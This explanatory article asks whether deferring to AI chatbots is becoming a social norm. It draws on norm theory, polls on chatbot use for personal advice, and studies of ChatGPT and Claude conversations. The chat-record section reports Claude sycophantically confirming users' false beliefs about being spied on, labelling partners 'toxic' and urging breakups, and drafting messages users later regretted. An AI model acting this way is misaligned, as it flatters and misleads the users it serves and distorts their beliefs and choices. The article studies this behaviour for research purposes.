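# Deference to AI judgment as a social norm

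## What would make deferring to AI a social norm?

People defer to an AI system when they adopt its judgment because the system gave it, instead of weighing the reasons themselves. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people increasingly ask about jobs, friendships and relationships. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow a practice because they believe that others follow it and think people ought to. A practice can be widespread without being a norm, since people can skip many common activities without anyone criticizing them. Determining whether deference to AI is becoming a norm therefore requires evidence about what people believe others do and expect, not just counts of users.

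The answer matters to researchers who study gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. A norm can be harder to drop than a private habit because other people may disapprove of those who break it. If deferring to AI became expected, people could hand over many of their decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome.

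### Consulting, relying and deferring

Suppose Ruth has a job offer from a firm in another city. It pays more, but she would see less of her children. Before she calls a former colleague or talks it over at home, she describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether she should accept. The chatbot recommends that she turn the offer down.

So far Ruth has only consulted the chatbot. Consulting means asking an AI system for information or an opinion before deciding, whatever one then does with the answer. Ruth may still find the reply shallow and take the job.

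Ruth relies on the chatbot once its advice affects what she does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is acting on another party's advice, from trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. Ruth might rely on the chatbot for one point, such as that the new pension terms look worse than her present ones, then check the terms and weigh them against the salary herself.

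Ruth defers if she turns the job down because the chatbot recommended doing so, and lets that recommendation replace her own weighing of the reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange distinguishes between treating an AI output as a contributory reason, which a user adds to her other reasons, and treating it as a pre-emptive reason, which replaces them. Lange calls both "deference", but limiting the word to replacement is more helpful here because it marks the point at which Ruth's own view of her pension and her children stops affecting the result.

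The three cases look the same to an observer, because Ruth declines the offer and agrees with the chatbot whether she deferred to it, relied on it for the pension terms, or had already decided the night before. Anyone who measures deference by how often people end up agreeing with an AI will count all three cases as deference.

Asking whether the advice was right doesn't help either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers on human-AI decision-making use "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Those terms suit an X-ray, where a later test can show who was wrong. Ruth's decision has no correct answer to check against, and she can defer to good advice as easily as to bad.

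*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference, in very difficult judgments, as relying on someone or something else because one sees it as more capable than oneself. The paper gives the contrasting example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take, so its owner learns from experience how far to trust it. A chatbot's reliability, however, varies from one question to the next, and its fluent language seems to encourage people to accept the text without checking it.

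*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, so that they override both intuition and deliberation. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does a sum while the person still directs the reasoning. A person who surrenders mistakes the machine's decision for her own. Deference is broader, since Ruth could also defer knowingly, having concluded that the chatbot has better information about the labour market than she does.

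People seem to treat consulting an AI and handing a decision over to it as different acts. Park and colleagues gave 121 participants in the US and the UK eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Three chatbot advisors answered each one, with replies tailored to the participant's score on a values questionnaire. One advisor recommended the option the participant's values favoured but argued for it from the competing value, one argued from the participant's preferred value for the opposite decision, and one matched the participant on both. When asked which they would rather consult, participants most often chose the second advisor (40% of choices), which would be an odd choice for someone who intended to follow the advice. When considering new tasks, they chose no advisor in 12% of cases if the task was consultation and in 38%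 if the advisor would act on their behalf. These tasks were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and letting software act is not the same as adopting its judgment. Still, the gap is wide enough that figures on how often people consult AI should not be treated as measures of how often they defer to it.

### Habits, descriptive norms and injunctive norms

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot before every large decision. She may do it because it suits her. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses tooth-brushing as her model of a shared habit, because she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. Her example of winter coats in Pittsburgh is closer to the case of AI. People there expect one another to wear coats and would be puzzled by someone who didn't, but they wear them because of the cold. Chatbots may likewise be useful to each person separately,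 and in that case Ruth would keep asking even if all her friends stopped.

A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group usually do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, explain that people follow such norms because they assume that if everyone does something, it is probably sensible. Ruth may ask a chatbot for advice because her friends all asked one before changing jobs and seemed no worse off. People can follow a descriptive norm without any social pressure to do so. Bicchieri gives the example of someone who keeps retirement savings out of the stock market when all their friends and co-workers invest theirs. The others may find this choice too cautious, but they don't blame the person for it.

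An injunctive norm is what people believe others in their group approve or disapprove of, and it works through the prospect of social sanctions. It is easy to confuse with a descriptive norm, which is what people believe others do, because people mostly do what they approve of. Cialdini and colleagues separated the two in a hospital car park, where 139 visitors returned to their cars to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter. Some visitors saw a stranger, working for the experimenters, drop a handbill on the floor, and others saw the stranger just walk by. When the stranger walked by, 32% of visitors littered in the dirty car park and 14% in the clean one. When the stranger dropped the handbill, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. The fall from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant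 by itself, though the overall pattern was. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread at the time, but seeing what others had done still influenced people. By analogy, visible use of AI could lead people to use it even where they believe others disapprove, so evidence about one kind of norm cannot replace evidence about the other.

### Bicchieri's definition

A social norm needs both kinds of belief and more. Bicchieri's full definition, in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, starts with a rule of behaviour R, a type of situation S and a population P. In Ruth's case, R could be "ask an AI before you accept or refuse a job", S any serious job offer, and P the people in her line of work. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions.

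For deferring to AI to be a social norm, people must know that the rule exists and that it applies in the kind of situation they face. They must also prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe enough of the group follows it (the empirical expectation) and enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it (the normative expectation). For some people, these expectations are enough, because they accept what others expect of them as legitimate. Others must also believe that those who expect them to conform want them to and may sanction them if they do not.

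Unlike a habit, following a norm is conditional on what other people do or expect. If Ruth would still want to ask a chatbot after coming to believe that her colleagues had stopped asking and no longer cared whether she did, she has a habit. If she would stop only on learning that the others had stopped, she is following a descriptive norm, which in Bicchieri's scheme depends only on empirical expectations, meaning beliefs about what others do.

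A friend who tells Ruth that she should have asked ChatGPT may mean only that it would have saved her an evening. Bicchieri counts that as a prudential "ought", which doesn't create a social norm. For a social norm, the friend would have to mean that Ruth was careless and owed it to her family or her employer to ask. A survey question that uses the word "should" can easily lead researchers to count both meanings together.

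Several consequences follow for the case of AI:

- Beliefs about others do the work, and they can be wrong. Bicchieri cites a study from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords interviewed said that they would rent to an unmarried couple, while they guessed that only half of other landlords would.
- People differ in how many followers they need to see before they join. That is why a norm's spread can turn on a tipping point, the share of visible followers above which a practice grows by itself.
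- The same behaviour can be a norm of one kind in one group and of another kind elsewhere. Bicchieri compares an office's dress-down Friday, which staff may ignore, with the dress code of a Los Angeles gang, whose members punish departures from it. Consulting an AI could be a fashion among Ruth's friends and an obligation at her firm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes a rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which beliefs about others are not enough. A significant share of the group must actually hold the attitude in question, and a significant share must know this. If most people in an office privately dislike running decisions past a chatbot but each thinks the rest insist on it, Bicchieri would call this a social norm, and Brennan and his co-authors would not. Bicchieri's account better explains what people do.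 The entry notes that often only beliefs about what others think one should do affect behaviour, and that a person's own opinion of what is right may not.

Bicchieri's definition also fits less neatly because it confines social norms to situations where self-interest conflicts with what would be good for everyone, such as sharing food or keeping a promise. If asking a chatbot is quick, free and useful, Ruth has no temptation to skip it and needs no norm to make her do it. The conflict appears when asking means giving up something she values, perhaps privacy or making her own decisions about her life, while other people stand to gain from her having asked. Those people include an employer who will answer for her mistakes and a husband who will have to move house. If nobody else has a stake, a descriptive norm is probably the most that can form.

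### Four tests for the evidence

The definition yields four questions to put to any evidence that deference to AI is becoming a norm.

1. Is the practice common?
2. Do people believe that it is common?
3. Do people believe that others approve of it?
4. Does anyone pay a price for not doing it?

Each question has to be asked twice, once about consulting AI and once about deferring to it, because these are different rules. Ruth's colleagues might mildly disapprove if she didn't ask a chatbot, but find it acceptable for her to ignore its answer.

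The penalty in the last question can be anything from that raised eyebrow to dismissal or legal liability. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, a later book by Bicchieri, mentions gossip and marginalization in later dealings as penalties people expect for breaking a rule about sharing food. A social norm can exist without enforcement, but a penalty is the best practical sign of one because the conditional preference is otherwise so hard to see. Someone who would rather decide alone but consults the chatbot to avoid reproach is plainly not acting from habit.

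Most published figures measure only how much people use AI. They come from surveys in which people report their own use, or from the records of chatbot companies. High use could mean that people use chatbots for their own reasons, as they wear winter coats because they are cold, or that they are following a fashion or a full social norm. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask people whether they think their colleagues use AI and what they think those colleagues would say to someone who didn't, and then find out what happens to people who don't use it.

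Some research on norms and AI also looks at what people usually do without testing whether others approve. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 UK participants to imagine being a new consultant who had to write a market analysis and could get help from an AI tool or a senior analyst. Each participant read which option colleagues or the boss usually chose, which one the consultant chose, and that the client disliked the report. On a five-point scale, regret was about 0.25 points higher when the choice went against the usual practice and 0.89 points higher when the consultant had used AI. The extra regret over using AI fell by nearly half when AI was the usual choice.

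The group averages bear more directly on the fourth question. Participants whose consultant had asked the analyst reported nearly the same regret whether that was the usual practice (3.13 with colleagues as the model, 3.28 with the boss) or using AI was (3.10 and 3.42). Almost all the extra regret from breaking with custom was among those whose consultant had used AI where others asked a person. But regret in an imagined role is a weak stand-in for a sanction, and Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out injunctive norms, so participants learned what others in the office did but not what they would think of someone who did otherwise.

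## How many people ask AI before deciding, and do they trust it?

About half of American adults now use a chatbot, but far fewer ask one for personal advice. Most 2026 estimates put that share between one in ten and one in four, depending on the question's wording. People also seem more willing to trust AI for information than for decisions. Pollsters rarely ask whether an AI's advice replaced someone's own judgment, so their figures are much better evidence of how many people consult AI than of how many defer to it.

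### The rise in use since 2023

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked about chatbots since 2023. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The figure was 33% in August 2024, but Pew asked then whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back would truthfully answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the change in wording should have lowered the count. If anything, the real growth was probably larger than 16 points.

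Pew's 18% figure for 2023 doesn't belong in the same series as the 49% figure, because it counts only people who had used ChatGPT, while the later figure covers all such products. ChatGPT use rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, when Pew again switched to asking about current use.

Other pollsters find rapid growth too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. That is well above Pew's 49%, perhaps because "AI" covers more than chatbots. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

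Chatbot use varies widely by age and income. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. The share is 66% among people with upper incomes and 41% among those with lower incomes. These differences matter more here than the national average because a norm belongs to a particular group. Most of a 25-year-old's friends probably use a chatbot, unlike most of her grandmother's.

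Much of this use has little to do with making decisions. Gottfried and colleagues report that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for work tasks. Only 20% use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day.

Among the half who don't use chatbots, two-thirds say they are unlikely to start within a year, and 60% cite lack of interest as a major reason. Only 3% cite fear of being judged for using one as a major reason, and another 11% as a minor one. Pew didn't ask whether anyone had criticized them for not using a chatbot.

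### Who asks for personal advice

The use of chatbots for personal advice varies even more with age than chatbot use in general. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. Pew interviewed 723 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of up to 4.3 points, so the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 16% to 24%.

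Other American polls give higher totals. Quinnipiac found that 15% of adults had used AI for personal advice. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,082 people in April and found that 25% had used it for advice on a personal matter, 19% said they would consider it, and 50% said they would not. For health advice, 30% had asked an AI and 42% ruled it out.

Elon University ran a survey in May 2026, with help from Washington Post staff on the questions. Using its results, Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classify 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". As Newsday noted, that category includes people who sought entertainment as well as those who wanted relationship advice or company. Among these users, 66% had used AI for entertainment in the past six months and 38% for personal advice. If everyone who sought personal advice fell into the category, they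 made up about 10% of online adults, the same share as in Pew's survey. Elon University (2026) also reports that 31% of companion users, or about 8% of online adults, consider their chatbot a friend.

Ipsos' *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports that 18% of Britons have used AI for advice on personal problems. The University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute found that 31% of regular users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, used them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

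The highest figure comes from a poll of 507 American adults for George Mason University in December 2025. According to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, 53.6% of them used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, Pew found that only 49% of adults used a chatbot for any purpose. Both polls were meant to represent all adults, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The smaller George Mason sample probably included too many chatbot users.

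| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | Ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults |
| Rainie and Husser, US | Used AI for personal advice in the past six months | 38% of companion users, or about 10% of online adults |
| Quinnipiac University, US | Have used AI for personal advice | 15% of adults |
| Ipsos, UK | Have used AI for advice on personal problems or issues | 18% of respondents |
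| YouGov, US | Have used AI for advice on a personal matter | 25% of respondents |
| Oxford Internet Institute, UK | Use language models for personal and emotional support | 31% of regular users |
| Open Minds, US | Use chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% of respondents |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from how people interpret the wording. Ruth, who asked a chatbot about her job offer, would probably say she had sought advice on a personal matter. She might well say no to Pew's "emotional support or advice", because she wanted help with a pension and a salary and wasn't upset. Pew's wording is likely to miss some people who consult AI before an important decision. It also includes people with no decision to make, such as someone who complains to a chatbot about her sister after a quarrel.

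When a survey asks whether people have "ever" used AI for advice, someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology counts the same as someone who consults it before every difficult conversation. Pew asked chatbot users how often they use one, and 31% said less than several times a week, but it didn't ask how often they sought advice. An "ever used" figure can also rise when current use doesn't, because people who try something and give it up stay in the count.

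A percentage can be several times higher or lower depending on which group is counted. Rainie and Husser found that 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, which is about 14% of online adults. Similarly, Pew's figure for emotional support or advice rises from 10% to 20% when only chatbot users are counted.

Pollsters also differ in how they find people. For the Elon survey, YouGov interviewed members of online panels and matched them to census data on gender, age, race and education. This corrects for having too many graduates or too few older men. It can't fully correct the sample if people who choose to answer surveys online are keener on chatbots than others of the same age and schooling. Online panels also leave out adults who don't use the internet. Pew interviews some people by telephone, which helps it reach those adults. But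 most people Pew approaches never join its panel or later leave it, and its cumulative response rate was 3%.

People may also under-report their use out of embarrassment, which would make all these figures too low. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the panels' likely bias towards keen users.

Few of these polls asked about decisions directly. The Elon survey came closest when it asked companion users whether they had ever used AI to help them explore particular questions. Of these users, 41% had done so for financial questions, 39% for their career or education, 31% for family matters such as whether to have children or where to live, and 11% for voting. In the same survey, 59% of companion users, or about 16% of online adults, called AI very or moderately helpful with personal decisions. In a YouGov poll, 15% said they had used AI for life decisions. A reasonable estimate is therefore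 that around one in six Americans have brought a large personal decision to an AI at least once, though this rests on only two polls with different wording.

Asking AI is most widespread in health. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that a quarter use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Similar shares use them to understand what a doctor has told them, such as a diagnosis or a lab result. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. Many seem to consult a chatbot alongside a doctor. YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,494 adults in July and found that 19% say AI helps them prepare to speak to a health professional, while a third see no advantage in using it for health information.

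### Altman's remark about young people

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in May 2025 that young people "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do" (Fortune, 2025). In his next sentence, he said that ChatGPT has "the full context on every person in their life" (Quartz). He was speaking at an event held by Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI.

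This is wrong as a description of young people in general. Nine months later, after use had grown further, a third of Americans under 30 still didn't use any chatbot. Only 20% of that age group used one for emotional support or advice, and 27% for medical advice. In the Elon survey, companion users made up 36% of online adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49. Even among companion users aged 18 to 44, only 48% had ever asked AI about their career or education, and 38% about family matters.

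Free Malaysia Today's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reports a higher figure from a YouGov poll in England. Around 40% of young people there turn to AI for advice, support or company, though this includes people who only want someone to talk to. One in ten of those who turn to AI said they had nobody else.

Altman may have meant only the keenest young users of ChatGPT, since he was also talking about people who connect it to their files and save complex prompts. The surveys can't rule that out. None of them asked young people to list their recent life decisions and say which ones they had taken to a chatbot. OpenAI's conversation records wouldn't settle this either, because they leave out the decisions people made without ChatGPT.

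His remark that they ask ChatGPT "what they should do" also suggests that young people want a verdict, and never deciding without one would be close to a rule. The evidence suggests that a substantial minority of young adults sometimes ask AI about personal matters, and that they ask far more often than people their grandparents' age.

### Trust in information and trust in decisions

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), together with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed people in 47 countries. They questioned more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than half were unwilling to trust AI. It is unclear what they had in mind, since someone could distrust AI in general and still believe what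 a chatbot tells her about her pension.

Questions about trust in AI on specific topics are more informative. ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, found that 16% of Generation Z (born roughly between 1997 and 2012) completely trust AI platforms for financial information and another 48% somewhat trust them. Those figures are higher than for influencers and social media. The Oxford Internet Institute found that 38% of its British respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for advice on personal relationships, while 63% to 70% trusted the accuracy of the models' information at least somewhat on topics such as health and legal matters. For most topics, respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than language models.

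Trust is lower when pollsters mention decisions. In a spring survey of 1,099 American citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 5% trust AI a great deal to make ethical decisions and 18% trust it a fair amount, while 36% don't trust it at all. In Britain, a December 2025 YouGov survey found that 34% of adults had used AI tools frequently in the past year, but only 18% trust AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval.

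These polls used different scales and asked different people, so the size of the gap between 64% in Australia and 18% in Britain is not meaningful. Still, its direction fits Park and colleagues' finding that participants more often refused an AI that would act for them than one they would only consult. The decision questions are also weak because "make decisions" may bring to mind a computer that refuses a loan or fires a worker. Ruth might defer to a chatbot about her job offer and still not describe that as letting AI decide.

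People who talk to AI about their lives trust it more. Among companion users in the Elon survey, 12% trust its information and advice completely and 35% quite a lot. 54% think AI is smarter than they are, including 32% who think it is a lot smarter, which could incline them to defer to it. But 35% say AI seems to agree with them too much, and 59% would rather talk with friends or family, compared with 11% who would rather talk with AI. In the English poll, only 6% of those who talk to chatbots trusted them more than a person.

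One American poll comes closer to measuring deference, because it covers what people did with the advice. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58% of heavy users, defined as those who use AI daily, had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults. The 58% could include many people who followed a recipe or used a spreadsheet formula, which hardly anyone would check with a second source. It could also include Ruth if she had thought the advice over carefully by herself, and it would leave out people who checked elsewhere but didn't weigh the reasons.

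### Use can rise while opinion sours

Individuals who use AI more tend to trust it more. Rainie and Husser found that 66% of companion users who talk to AI daily trust its information and advice completely or quite a lot, compared with 11% of those who use it only a few times a year. A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use AI more or whether they come to trust it because it has served them well.

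Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic about AI. In that group, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 14% expect it to help. Among people aged 65 and over, who use chatbots the least, 35% expect harm. Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on them personally, with 37% expecting it to be negative and 20% positive.

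Opinion of AI has also worsened while use has grown. According to Gallup (2026), American attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. For several tasks, fewer people than before said AI does better than a person, and more said it does about as well. Quinnipiac and Pew both found use rising over much of the same period.

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because people can expect AI to harm society and still believe its answers. In Pew's survey, 58% of chatbot users said that chatbots make them better informed, and only 10% said that chatbots make them less informed. Asked about their relationships with other people, 13% said that chatbots help, 15% said that they hurt, and most saw no effect.

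Average trust among users also depends on who the users are. When only enthusiasts used chatbots, nearly all users trusted them. As more skeptical people start using them, average trust can fall even if nobody has changed their mind. Still, 45% of non-users told Pew that doubts about accuracy were a major reason they don't use chatbots.

People who distrust AI may still have several reasons to start using it. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers University report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". If much of the growth in use comes from people who are expected to use AI, a further loss of trust might do little to reduce use, because they would keep asking AI in order to satisfy someone else.

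## What do chat records show about people handing over decisions?

Chat records suggest that people often ask chatbots for help with decisions but rarely hand over their judgment entirely. In the largest study of the question, extreme cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though milder cases were much more common, especially when people talked about relationships. Because the records contain what people typed, they avoid the faulty memories and embarrassment that distort surveys, but they don't show what people did after closing the chat.

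### How software rates a million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain carried out the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations for them. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group.

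The main scales measure disempowerment potential, which is how far a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, or to value judgments and actions that are not the user's own. It comes in three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential** arises when the AI could leave a user with false beliefs. Some users described technical glitches and other mundane events as proof that people were spying on them, and Claude confirmed it.
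- **Value judgment distortion potential** arises when a user leaves moral judgments to the AI. Some users asked whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave.
- **Action distortion potential** arises when a user leaves decisions or actions that involve personal values to the AI. Some users had Claude write every message in a courtship, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

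These ratings don't measure deference. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring can be harmless, as when a child follows a parent's guidance. Reality distortion often involves the opposite of deference, since its most common cause was sycophancy, where Claude went along with what the user already believed. The other two scales come closer to measuring deference, but they mostly capture habits rather than single decisions. Ruth's question about her job offer would probably rate as mild even if she did exactly what the chatbot recommended, because she asked for input on only one decision.

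The ratings also contain errors. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other, but this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, mistakes would make up most of the severe cases it found. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

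Results can also depend on how researchers word the questions that the model answers. Anthropic found this in 2026 when it let outside researchers use the same kind of tool. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read those conversations. The rates below are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

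### How often it happens

Anthropic published these approximate rates alongside the paper:

| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level, where a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. It is the most common kind at the moderate level, where a user regularly hands over some significant decisions, typically by asking "what should I do". Moderate cases were about 50 times as common as severe ones, and they are the behaviour that a norm of deferring to AI would most plausibly involve.

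Even low rates add up to large numbers. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of those would have severe reality distortion potential, 17,000 would have severe action distortion potential and 885,000 would have moderate action distortion potential.

The assumed volume of 100 million conversations a day is probably too low for ChatGPT. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that its users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which would mean an average of 26 messages per conversation. The number of people could be much smaller than the number of conversations if the same users come back every day. ChatGPT's rates may also differ from Claude's.

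The rates differ widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, although the figure in Anthropic's chart is nearer 9.5%. The rate was 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, which pulls the average down. The rate for relationships is therefore better evidence than the average of whether a norm of deferring could form in that area.

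### Treating the AI as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but could make disempowerment more likely. One is authority projection, in which a user ranks the AI's judgment above their own, for example by writing "you know better than me". Most of these users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. The model also mistakenly flagged some users who had ordered Claude to call *them* "Master".

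Severe authority projection appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. The other factors were dependence on the AI to get through the day (1 in 2,500), emotional attachment to it (1 in 1,200) and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis (1 in 300). The stronger any of these factors was, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. Part of that link may come from the method, since one model produced both ratings from the same text. A message such as "tell me what to do" could raise the scores for both authority projection and action distortion.

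### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about their own health, which creates the potential for harm. Whether harm follows depends on how the doctor uses this power.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users sent a relative or ex-partner a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual value judgment distortion.

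These figures are probably too low, because they count only users who noticed the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Most of those who adopted false beliefs never expressed regret and seemed to go on believing them. Regret is an even poorer measure of deference, since people who defer and are happy with the outcome have none to express. If Ruth turned down the job because Claude told her to and never regretted it, her conversation would not show that she had deferred.

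### The rise during 2025, and why users approved

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in over 500,000 conversations where users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button between late 2024 and late 2025. The share they rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

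The researchers don't know why the rate rose. People brought more personal topics to Claude, but the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic released new models in May 2025, but the rise took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Users may have become more comfortable asking for advice. Or the only change may have been in who clicked the feedback buttons. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain about them, and personal conversations would have become a larger share of the feedback.

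People who have used Claude for at least six months have 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in Carrigan (2026), *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*. Carrigan had expected people who use chatbots for tasks to gradually start talking to them about their lives. The finding is only weak evidence against this, because early users may have been more interested in work and study from the start.

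Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment than to conversations in general. They may have enjoyed hearing that they were right, or they may have wanted someone else to decide. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

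This could cause trouble if developers train chatbots on user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is software that scores replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as those picked without it, so training with such a model would probably neither cause the problem nor fix it.

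### Advice, information and tasks

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had a model classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. It labelled 49% of them "asking", 40% "doing" (the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task) and 11% "expressing" (the user shares views or feelings without making a request).

The study's "Asking" category is too broad to measure how often people seek advice. Its examples include both a factual question, which president came after Lincoln, and a request for advice, what to look for in a health plan. The study's topic labels separate the two somewhat better. By mid-2025, 24% of messages were requests for information that would be the same for anyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Another 29% were requests for guidance tailored to the user, such as a training plan, but over a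 third of those were for tutoring. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower measure that fits Ruth's question exactly. It counts only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, removed repeat users, and found that about 6% of the remaining conversations met this definition. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 12% relationships.

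These users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and in about 15% of the others. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and in 9% where they didn't, so some of the people who pushed back probably just got their own opinion back. Anthropic reports that in a test built on difficult past conversations, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

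| Study | What people did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Asked for information or advice | 49% of ChatGPT messages |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Asked ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task | 40% of messages |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Asked for guidance tailored to them, including tutoring | 29% of messages |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Asked for information that is the same for everyone | 24% of messages |
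| Anthropic | Asked what they should do in their personal lives | 6% of Claude conversations |

The shares can't be added together because the rows overlap and the units differ. The shares are still compatible with polls in which around one in six Americans say they have consulted an AI about a major personal decision, since many people could do so once or twice a year and use chatbots for other things the rest of the time.

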